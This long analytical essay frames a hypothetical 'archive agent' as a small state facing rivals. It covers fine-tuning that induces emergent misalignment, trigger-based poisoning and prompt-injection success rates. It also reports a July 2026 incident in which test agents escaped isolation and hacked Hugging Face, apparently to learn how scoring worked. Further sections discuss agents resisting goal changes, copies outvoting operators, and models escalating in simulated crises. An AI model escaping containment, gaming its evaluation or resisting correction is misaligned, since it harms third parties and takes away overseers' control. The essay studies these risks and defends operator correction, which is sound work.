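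One method is fine-tuning, additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the 2025 result that began this research. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code started to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

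Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used even less material in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then asked the models questions designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the worst of ten answers to each question. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it only to 0.39.

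Not every model is so easy to change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the effect while the model kept at least 90 per cent of the skill it was learning. The kind of text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did.

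These limits should reassure operators who worry about spoiling a model by accident, but they are less reassuring about a rival. A rival has no reason to stop training early, and it could train for the change it wants instead of relying on a side effect.

A rival without access to the model might still influence its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are much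 larger, or to attacks that give a model a new goal, which is harder than making it produce gibberish. But the result is evidence against the idea that a large model is safe because it learns from so much clean text.

The easiest method, prompt injection, requires no access to the model or its training. An attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 or eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

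Participants could see the conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with a similar overall success rate, in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Newer models may resist better, but a rival that can send the archive agent a thousand emails needs only one of them to work.

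### How complete the change is, and whether anyone can undo it

The new Estonian government controlled the ministries and the police, but it couldn't make Estonians forget that they had been independent. By contrast, a rival with full access to the archive agent can replace its instructions, memory and model on every machine it reaches, and nothing on those machines would hold the old goal. Injection is usually less thorough, because its effect tends to end with the task unless the agent saves the instruction in its notes.

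Undoing a change can be much quicker than ending an occupation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model. Vaugrante and colleagues had more mixed results. Retraining on correct trivia answers reduced the largest model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18, but the average for all three sizes fell only to 0.43, and the smallest model trained on insecure code didn't improve. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a trigger only slowly.

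A clean backup is the more dependable remedy, if someone made it before the change. It doesn't help against poisoned training data, because every backup of the model contains the same trigger.

Someone outside the agent also has to want the change undone. In 1990 Finland could declare for itself that the limits on its forces no longer applied, but an agent modified to mine cryptocurrency has no reason to restore its old goal, because the archive takes up servers it could use for mining.

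### Whether the victim can know

Iranians knew in 1953 that they had lost their prime minister, although the CIA did not publicly acknowledge its part until 2013. An agent might also detect that it has changed. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models to rate their own misalignment, the average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after harmful training and fell to 0.19 after retraining. Operators may therefore learn something useful just by asking an agent about itself.

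But a model that describes itself as harmful may still prefer to act harmfully. When asked what they would prefer to do in various situations, the models trained on wrong trivia answers chose the harmful option about 92 per cent of the time. The smaller retrained models also described themselves more favourably than their behaviour justified. A rival that planned the change could presumably train the agent to report nothing unusual.

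Other changes are harder to notice. A poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss it. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. In one, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and then give its user an ordinary summary of the inbox. Attestation could reveal that someone had replaced the agent's program, but it wouldn't detect an email that caused the original program to misbehave.

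### Why surrender may save nothing

Many small states have preserved a great deal by surrendering on terms. Denmark surrendered quickly in 1940 and kept its own government for more than three years of the occupation. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory in 1944 and stayed independent. Danes and Finns still wanted much the same things afterward, and they were there to benefit from whatever the terms had preserved.

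An agent may keep running after it loses everything it values. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist changes its goal to burning them. Ceasing to exist would have served the agent's original goal better. Bostrom calls the preservation of an agent's final goals "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival for agents that can copy themselves.

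*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains that an agent considering a new goal has not adopted it yet, so it judges both goals by the old one. An agent that wants paperclips would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and it would usually keep the old goal.

A government facing the destruction of its country may have good reason to let a stronger power replace it, but the archive agent may have more reason to prefer deletion to being rewritten. If the agent surrenders five servers, the archive stays online. If a rival deletes all ten copies of the agent, the archive goes down, but the operators see the outage and can restore a backup. If the rival rewrites the copies instead, the altered copies still hold the passwords and could quietly corrupt the files for months.

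So the content of the terms matters more for an agent than for a state. The agent can safely give up money or servers that the archive doesn't need, but it can't safely let a rival edit its instructions in return for a promise to change only one line, because nothing would hold the rival to that promise.

Some changes to a goal can still serve that goal. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if nobody trusts it, so it could have reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Writing a limit of twelve servers into the archive agent's goal would be a similar change, and would resemble the limit on Finland's army.

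Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that drops a goal stops pursuing it only once the goal is no longer its own, and so never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she chooses not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

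The critic seems right about an agent that cares how the wall ends up, and the archive agent cares about the archive in the same way. But if the paper is right, instrumental rationality gives an agent no reason to resist being rewritten. That would help operators who need to correct their agents, but it would be a problem for those who expect an agent to protect itself.

### When the change is a correction

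The people best able to modify an agent are usually those entitled to correct it: the company that trained its model and the operators who wrote its instructions. Most safety researchers want them to keep that ability. Designers make mistakes, and making an agent more capable doesn't remove them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so designers have to put them in. In the experiments above, fine-tuning repaired models as well as damaging them, and an agent that could block every change to its goal could also block the repairs.

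The comparison with sovereign states is weakest when the developer changes an agent's code. Calling the developer a rival assumes, without argument, that the agent is entitled to keep its present goal against the wishes of the people who gave it that goal. Correcting an agent is more like an election than a conquest, since voters can replace a government and reverse its policies against its wishes without wronging it.

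The argument for goal-content integrity still suggests that an agent might resist modification. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the related argument about self-preservation. Something that helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with all of them taken together, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how much weight each has. The argument about modification has the same gap. If the archive agent also has the goal of accepting its operators' corrections, and that goal has enough weight, resisting a correction would be a loss by the agent's own standards.

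Designing such an agent is difficult. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter contrasts two kinds of agent. Let s_t be the state of the world on day t and V_t the goal that the agent has on that day. One kind judges every future day by its present goal, V_0, and so maximises the expected value of

Σ V_0(s_t).

It has reason to resist any change that would leave V_0 less satisfied. The other kind judges each day by whatever goal it will have then, and maximises the expected value of

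Σ V_t(s_t).

An agent that doesn't mind a change of goal as such still has reason to give itself an easy one. If the archive agent scores a point for each day online and expects five days of failures in the next hundred, it expects 95 points. It could get 100 by changing its goal to something that can't fail, such as keeping an empty folder. The commenter believes that no one has yet satisfactorily described an agent that is indifferent to being changed.

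A developer can also abuse its access. A company that supplied the archive agent's model and owned one of the agent's rivals might alter the model to favour that rival. The operators could then pursue a complaint against the company under their contract or in court. Letting the agent decide which of its developer's changes were legitimate would be dangerous, because a faulty agent might reject the corrections it most needed.

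### Agreement among copies

A good defence would stop a rival's changes but allow the operators' changes. Keeping copies on separate hosts may help against rivals. If a rival rewrites one copy, the others still have the original instructions, so the operators could require many copies to agree before the agent spends money or deletes anything.

A rewritten copy can send false messages, and can send different ones to different copies. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many copies are needed for the others to agree anyway. Without digital signatures, tolerating f corrupted copies requires 3f + 1 copies in total, so tolerating one takes four copies and tolerating two takes seven.

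Three copies of an agent can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be lying. Suppose copy A announces whether to keep or delete a file. If A is honest, any other honest copy must follow the announcement, and if A is lying, B and C must still do the same thing. B hears "keep" from A, but C reports having heard "delete". B can't tell whether C is lying or A told them different things. If C is the liar, B has to follow A, so B must keep the file whenever it receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, C must delete the file if it heard "delete" from A and "keep" from B. But if A is the liar, B and C are both honest and have done opposite things.

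Adding a fourth copy, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare what A told them with what the other two report, and follow the majority. If A is honest and one of the others lies, the liar is outvoted two to one. If A is the liar, the other three report truthfully, so they compare the same three messages and reach the same decision. The method requires each copy to know who sent a message and to notice when one fails to arrive.

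The archive agent could tolerate three corrupted copies out of ten if every deletion needed seven approvals, because the seven honest copies could still approve a deletion and the three corrupted ones could not do so alone. But a host can change everything that runs on its machines, so the number of hosts matters as much as the number of copies. If five hosts each ran two copies, the agent could tolerate one dishonest host, but two acting together would control four copies. If one host ran all ten, voting would give no protection against that host.

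A shared flaw does the same damage. If a rival's attack has a 10 per cent chance of working on any given copy, and the copies fail independently, the chance that it corrupts four or more of the ten is about 1.3 per cent. If an attack that works on one copy works on all of them, the chance is 10 per cent, and the ten copies are no safer than one. Poisoned training data would produce such a shared flaw in every copy that used the same model.

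Using different models gives some protection against attacks, but not complete protection. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed-source models in their competition. They also found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Agents that discuss a decision before voting run a further risk, because a corrupted copy could use the discussion to corrupt the others. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, point out that injected instructions can spread from one agent to another, and that the assumptions of traditional work on fault tolerance don't cover agents that communicate in ordinary language. Copies that exchange only fixed "yes" and "no" messages avoid most of this danger, but they can't explain to one another why a request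 looks suspicious.

The operators also need a way to override the vote, or the copies could outvote the people entitled to correct them. The operators could sign each authorised change with a secret key and make every copy accept changes signed with it, but a rival that stole the key would then control all ten copies at once. It would be safer to divide the key among five people and require three of them to approve each change. A rival would then have to compromise three people instead of one, and the copies still could not block an authorised change.

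## Comparing the speed of an attack with the speed of help

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled the country within about two days. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion on the first day, and American troops began to reach neighbouring Saudi Arabia within a week. That is quick for an army, but too late to prevent the occupation. Finland held out for three and a half months in the Winter War, but Britain and France were still preparing an expedition when the Finns made peace.

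What matters, then, is how long help takes compared with the attack. A protector can prevent a defeat only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the attack needs to succeed.

Suppose a rival needs 50 minutes to take over the archive agent, about as long as one of Palisade Research's test agents needed to move to a new machine. An automated protector that responds within 15 minutes arrives in time. A protector whose staff need a day to approve a response is still faster than any army, but it takes about 29 times as long as the attack. In 1990, the first American troops took only about three times as long to arrive as Iraq took to conquer Kuwait.

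Even the automated protector would sometimes be late, because some attacks are shorter than the 50-minute average. If attack times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, a protector that responds in 15 minutes would be too late for 1 − e^(−15/50), or about 26 per cent, of attacks. To be late for only 5 per cent, it would have to respond within two and a half minutes.

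A protector that detects an attack in five minutes and acts in ten passes the test, unless it has to wait for permission from someone who is asleep. But if nobody has to give permission, false alarms will trigger a response too. A monitor that checks the archive every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, there would be ten or eleven false alarms a year, probably more than the number of real attacks. The automatic response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as freezing payments or blocking new logins, and people can decide later about anything permanent.

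The operators can also try to slow the attack. If a rival had to take ten servers one after another, at 50 minutes each, it would need more than eight hours. This doesn't help against a rival that can attack all ten at once.

### When restoration can replace defence

Kuwait regained its independence about seven months after it fell. Its government had escaped to Saudi Arabia, other states still recognised it, and most rejected Iraq's annexation. Kuwaitis at home and abroad wanted their country back, and the land was still there when the coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991.

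To restore the archive within a day or even an hour, an agent's operators need only a clean backup that the attacker can't reach and a host willing to run it. The archive must be online 99 days in every 100, which allows an average of one successful attack per 100 days if restoration takes a day, or 24 if it takes an hour. By the same standard, an absence as long as Kuwait's would be acceptable only about once in 57 years.

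Some losses are permanent, however quickly the agent is restored. An archive can serve a reader a day late, but an agent that answers emergency calls can't make up for a missed one. Restoring a backup also doesn't make a stolen password secret again, and if the flaw that let the attacker in is still there, the restored agent may be compromised the same way.

The protector must also be able to tell an attack from a decision by the operators. If the operators switch the agent off and an automated protector starts the backup 15 minutes later, it has overruled the people entitled to stop the agent. A safer protector would block intruders automatically and leave restoration to the operators.

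### Why speed rewards striking first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

A simple calculation shows when fear is enough. Let peace be worth V to a party, striking first F, and suffering a first strike S. If the party thinks the other will attack with probability p, waiting is worth

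p·S + (1 − p)·V.

Assume that striking first is worth F whatever the other party was planning. Striking is then better than waiting when

p > (V − F)/(V − S).

With V at 10, F at 7 and S at 0, the party strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 30 per cent likely. If attacks become so fast that the victim can hardly respond, F might rise to 9, and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

Being able to recover has the opposite effect. If a good backup raises S to 6 while F stays at 7, the party waits unless it thinks an attack is more than 75 per cent likely. If the other party can recover too, so that striking first is worth only 5, striking is never better than waiting. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines partly for this reason, since an enemy gains less from a surprise attack that leaves them intact. The agent's backup similarly reduces what a rival can gain by deleting the running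 copies, though unlike the missiles it threatens nobody.

This fear is probably weak between the archive agent and a rival a thousand times its size. The agent would gain little by striking first, and the rival has little to fear from it. The two rivals have more reason to fear each other, which would leave the agent between them, much like a buffer state.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such fears are most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and others can't tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. Even a state that wants only safety then has reason to get ready to strike. When defending is easier and the difference is visible, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

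Backups and repairs to an agent's own software are visibly defensive, but a protector that can break into an attacker's machine within 15 minutes could use the same ability to start an attack.

It is less clear which side has the advantage. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) argues that maintaining a strong defence inherently takes more resources than attacking, and that defenders may not adapt in time if agents can create new attacks within minutes. But in the paper's simulation, each side learned to counter the other's improvements after retraining. The paper also cites an experiment in which defenders recognised that an attacker was a language model and made it fail by changing their system's responses.

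### Simulated crises with language models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how language models behave when they can strike first. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) played 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions, with the same model on every side of a game. In each round, all agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Games lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

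| Condition | Games that ended in conflict | Share of agents that attacked | Conflicts that began in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, end unknown | 65% | 49.4% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59 of 65 |
| Known end after ten rounds | 100% | 82.5% | 60 of 80 |
| Messages allowed | 42.5% | 25.6% | 33 of 34 |

Adding a third agent would make conflict more likely even if no agent became more aggressive, because one more agent could start it. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49.4 to 62.1 per cent, so the models did behave differently.

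If both agents know which round is last, both will attack in that round because neither has any future peace to lose. That leaves no peace to protect in the round before, so they attack then too, and so on back to round one. An agent whose funding will run out on a publicly known date might face a similar problem.

Messages helped even though they were not binding. In some games, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, which would have removed the surprise. In 27 of the 34 conflicts that still occurred, one agent attacked another that had held back.

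GPT-5 ended up in conflict in 96.3 per cent of its games across all conditions, compared with 32.5 per cent for Sonnet. Sonnet never ended up in conflict in the basic game, but it did in every game with a known end.

These results do not show that fear of surprise caused the early attacks. In Chupilkin's instructions, attacking an idle opponent is the best outcome, better than peace, whereas Schelling's householder and burglar would both prefer peace. A single round of Chupilkin's game is a prisoner's dilemma, so temptation could explain the attacks just as well. GPT-5 gave both reasons, writing in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and in another that attacking was better whatever the other agent did. The instructions also don't specify whether payoffs add up over the rounds, so the models had to guess what a long peace was worth.

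The experiment provides even less evidence about a weak agent. All the players were equally strong, every attack succeeded immediately, and nobody could call for help. Chupilkin never varied the speed of an attack, and he warns against treating the results as evidence of how real states behave.

A second experiment put time pressure on the players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. One side had better technology and the other stronger conventional forces. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

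Deadlines changed the outcomes sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Each model played only a dozen games, so the exact percentages mean little. Across the games, threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

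The last result is discouraging for a weak party that hopes a stronger one will back down. But Payne's players were both superpowers with a great deal to lose by yielding, so the result may not apply to a company deciding whether ten servers are worth a fight. Chupilkin's models mostly used messages to keep the peace, while Payne's sometimes signalled restraint as they prepared to escalate. An agent that can communicate with a rival therefore can't assume that the rival's assurances are reliable.

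### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents carried out a real attack that left detailed records. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

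The times below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face server first gives the agents confidential data | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
| The agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11.5 hours |
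| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 days |
| An alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins to stop the test | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI announces the connection | 21 July | 10 days |

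Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. That is about fifteen times the 50 minutes assumed for the archive agent. A protector that could respond within a few hours might have stopped the attack, but one that needed a day for approval would still have been too late.

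Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the attack "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday 13 July, the agents had at least 43 hours before the attack was detected, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day. That change suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the weekend had slowed the company down.

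OpenAI's first delay was in deciding whether to act. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face, but staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Faster detection would not have helped with this alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

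The incident also shows that a restoration can be short-lived. OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. Less than 47 hours later, agents had again used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had blocked the earlier route, but the agents found another previously unknown flaw.

Jervis's second question is whether others can tell defence from attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial language models, the safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A defender that doesn't have such a model ready before an attack loses time finding and installing one.

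The accounts give different dates. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' earlier actions elsewhere. OpenAI's report dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face about the attack to 17 July, but Willison, relying on an OpenAI talk, dates it to 16 July.

The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked and why they stopped. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents attacked to get the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. In the same statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity. Wijk and colleagues say that activity dropped sharply on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use to them. The timing of the runs may therefore have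 helped limit the attack on Hugging Face.

On either account of the motive, the agents had no grievance against Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the attacking agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many small-state strategies aim to persuade a particular neighbour that an attack isn't worthwhile, so they have little effect on an attacker that hardly considers its victim.

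The quickest remedy would have been to ask OpenAI to stop its agents, which OpenAI began to do within six hours of the alert on 19 July. But Hugging Face still didn't know which company's model was behind the attack when it disclosed it. The two companies discovered the connection only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

A fast protector can block an attack without knowing who is responsible, but it can't punish fairly until it knows. Oesch and colleagues warn that the speed and opacity of such attacks make retaliation on suspicion more likely. In this case, the agents routed part of the attack through a server belonging to an unrelated customer of the cloud company Modal. A protector of Hugging Face that struck back at the apparent source within 15 minutes could have hit that customer and left OpenAI's agents running.

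## Finding out who would recognise the agent

Kuwait kept its legal standing as a state when Iraq overran it in 1990. A week after the invasion, the UN Security Council declared Iraq's annexation void. Western governments froze Kuwaiti assets to keep Iraq from taking them. After the war, a UN commission awarded about 52 billion dollars to people, companies and governments that had suffered losses, and Iraq finished paying in 2022.

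Recognition means that others accept a party as a member of their order, with a member's rights. It lets a small state make treaties, own property abroad, complain when attacked and regain its place after a defeat. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, with its own currency and elections, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Without wider recognition, it can't borrow from the World Bank in its own name. If a rival seized the archive agent's ten servers, the agent would have no standing to complain. Its operators could sue, but only for the loss of their own property.

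### Does recognition make a state?

On the declaratory view, which the Montevideo Convention adopts, a party that meets the Convention's four criteria is a state, and recognition only acknowledges that fact. On the constitutive view, acceptance by other states makes it a state.

Both views have awkward cases. Somaliland arguably met all four criteria for three decades without gaining the standing that matters in practice. If recognition makes a state, then Kosovo is a state for the United States but not for Serbia, and no rule sets how many states must recognise it.

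In 1982 the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg asked why weak African states persisted when their governments had lost control of much of the country. They distinguished empirical statehood, which is control of people and territory, from juridical statehood, which is the legal standing that other states grant. Around 1980 rival armies were fighting over Chad, yet it remained a member of the United Nations. Biafra had a working government and an army when it broke away from Nigeria in 1967, but only five states recognised it, and Nigeria retook it in 1970. Most African governments had pledged in 1964 to respect the colonial borders, and many had separatists of their own.

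This suggests that legal status can make up for weakness, although Lemke's finding that recognised states in the developing world gained little safety after 1945 is a reason for caution. An agent would first have to acquire the status, and it does badly on the Montevideo criteria:

- Permanent population: the agent's copies are the only candidates, and they are the agent itself rather than a people it governs. The archive's users are citizens of other countries.
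- Defined territory: a state's borders may be in dispute, but it must hold some land. The ten servers stand on land under somebody else's law.
- Government: the agent has a way of making decisions, perhaps by a vote among its copies. Lawyers look for effective and independent control, however, and the operators can overrule the agent, as they should be able to.
- Capacity for relations: the agent can negotiate by email, but its promises bind nobody unless the operators stand behind them. It would gain this capacity only if others began to accept its promises as binding.

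The declaratory view requires a state to have a people and a territory, and better software would not give an agent either. An agent could therefore gain legal status only if somebody decided to accept it. There is a precedent for this, since companies come into existence in much the same way. A company has no territory or population, and it becomes a legal person when a registrar enters it in a register.

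### The law that already covers agents

Unlike a polity beyond the reach of any empire's law, software agents operate inside a legal order that already treats them as things people own or use. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes today's AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. Those companies' leaders decide what happens to the systems, and the law backs their decisions. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else, but it does not recognise any AI system as a person.

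Being property gives the agent some legal protection. A rival that breaks into the archive's servers commits a crime in most countries, which is more protection than Sindh or Nagpur had against Britain. But this protection belongs to the operators, who can drop the complaint, sell the agent or settle with the rival, and the agent has no separate claim.

AI Frontiers counts four US states that have banned AI personhood (Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and now Tennessee) and bills in 12 states since 2022. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) records that Tennessee's bill passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending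 in late June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It defines AI broadly enough to cover the archive agent, since the definition includes software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would forbid government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, and lists AI alongside bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. The ban on recognition would presumably stop Missouri's authorities from honouring personhood that another state or country had granted.

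AI Frontiers expects the laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws mainly prevent judges from developing AI personhood case by case. Recent rulings give little sign that judges were about to do so. In March 2025 a US appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, so the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register a picture with his AI system as its author. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that named another of Thaler's systems as the inventor, but its patent office checks only formalities.

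Laws on organisations point most clearly the other way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members govern them through software rules. Tennessee therefore accepts an organisation governed by an algorithm but refuses personhood to AI. According to AI Frontiers, the bans on AI personhood also leave open whether agents may run an ordinary company, though Delaware, for one, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

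### Why anyone might grant an agent rights

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on the grounds of human safety rather than what AI systems might feel. They consider a human-level system whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has reason to switch it off or reprogram it, the system has reason to resist, and each does best by disabling the other first. Threatening punishment would do little to deter the system, since it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew more capable, and the right would benefit one side only at the other's expense.

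One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. But courts can enforce ordinary sales, and each sale leaves both parties a little better off. Over a long series of sales, these gains could be worth more to each side than defeating the other.

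In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual peace is worth 3 to each party and attacking a peaceful party is worth 5. If peace also brings each party trade worth t, mutual peace is worth 3 + t, which is better than attacking a peaceful party once t is more than 2. A party that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade can therefore remove the temptation to attack a peaceful party without removing the fear of a surprise attack.

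The argument is little help to a weak agent. Salib and Goldstein apply it to systems of moderate power, because people can turn off weaker ones, and very strong ones may need nothing from people. The archive agent is weak, so granting it rights would not make anyone much safer. It would instead have to offer its rivals trade worth more to them than its ten servers.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a community confers to solve practical problems. This is close to the constitutive view, since no property of an AI system would make it a person without collective recognition. A community can also confer parts of the bundle separately. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owners are out of reach, so the ship can be liable without having rights. New Zealand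 made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with the emphasis on what people owe the river.

Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned about an agent that pays its own server costs, keeps running after its owner dies and then harms someone. They suggest that a court could seize its money or halt its software. Legal personhood might therefore bring an agent only liabilities.

Lawmakers and legal experts quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* worry that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, when it told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the passenger might have won a claim against a defendant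 with no money.

To prevent this, Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents hold registered capital or insurance. Their model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business, which also capped the owner's liability. The cap is the proposal's weak point, because if an agent with a $5,000 fund does $50,000 of damage and liability stops at the fund, the victims recover a tenth of their loss. Leibo and colleagues reply that refusing personhood also leaves gaps, because an owner may escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

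Others worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time and that the law has long balanced them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. A hearing before shutdown would be useless against an attack that takes 50 minutes, so a workable rule might let operators or authorities stop an agent at once and require a hearing only before they delete it.

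### Substitutes, and who can withdraw them

Some of the benefits of recognition are available without personhood, but each depends on somebody who can take it away.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A company that owns the agent's assets | Property, contracts and access to courts | Its owners, or the state that registered it |
| An agent identifier | A way to tell the agent from impostors and trace it to a responsible person | Whoever issues it |
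| A registry of permissions | Proof of what the agent may do | The registrar, or whoever holds the main key |
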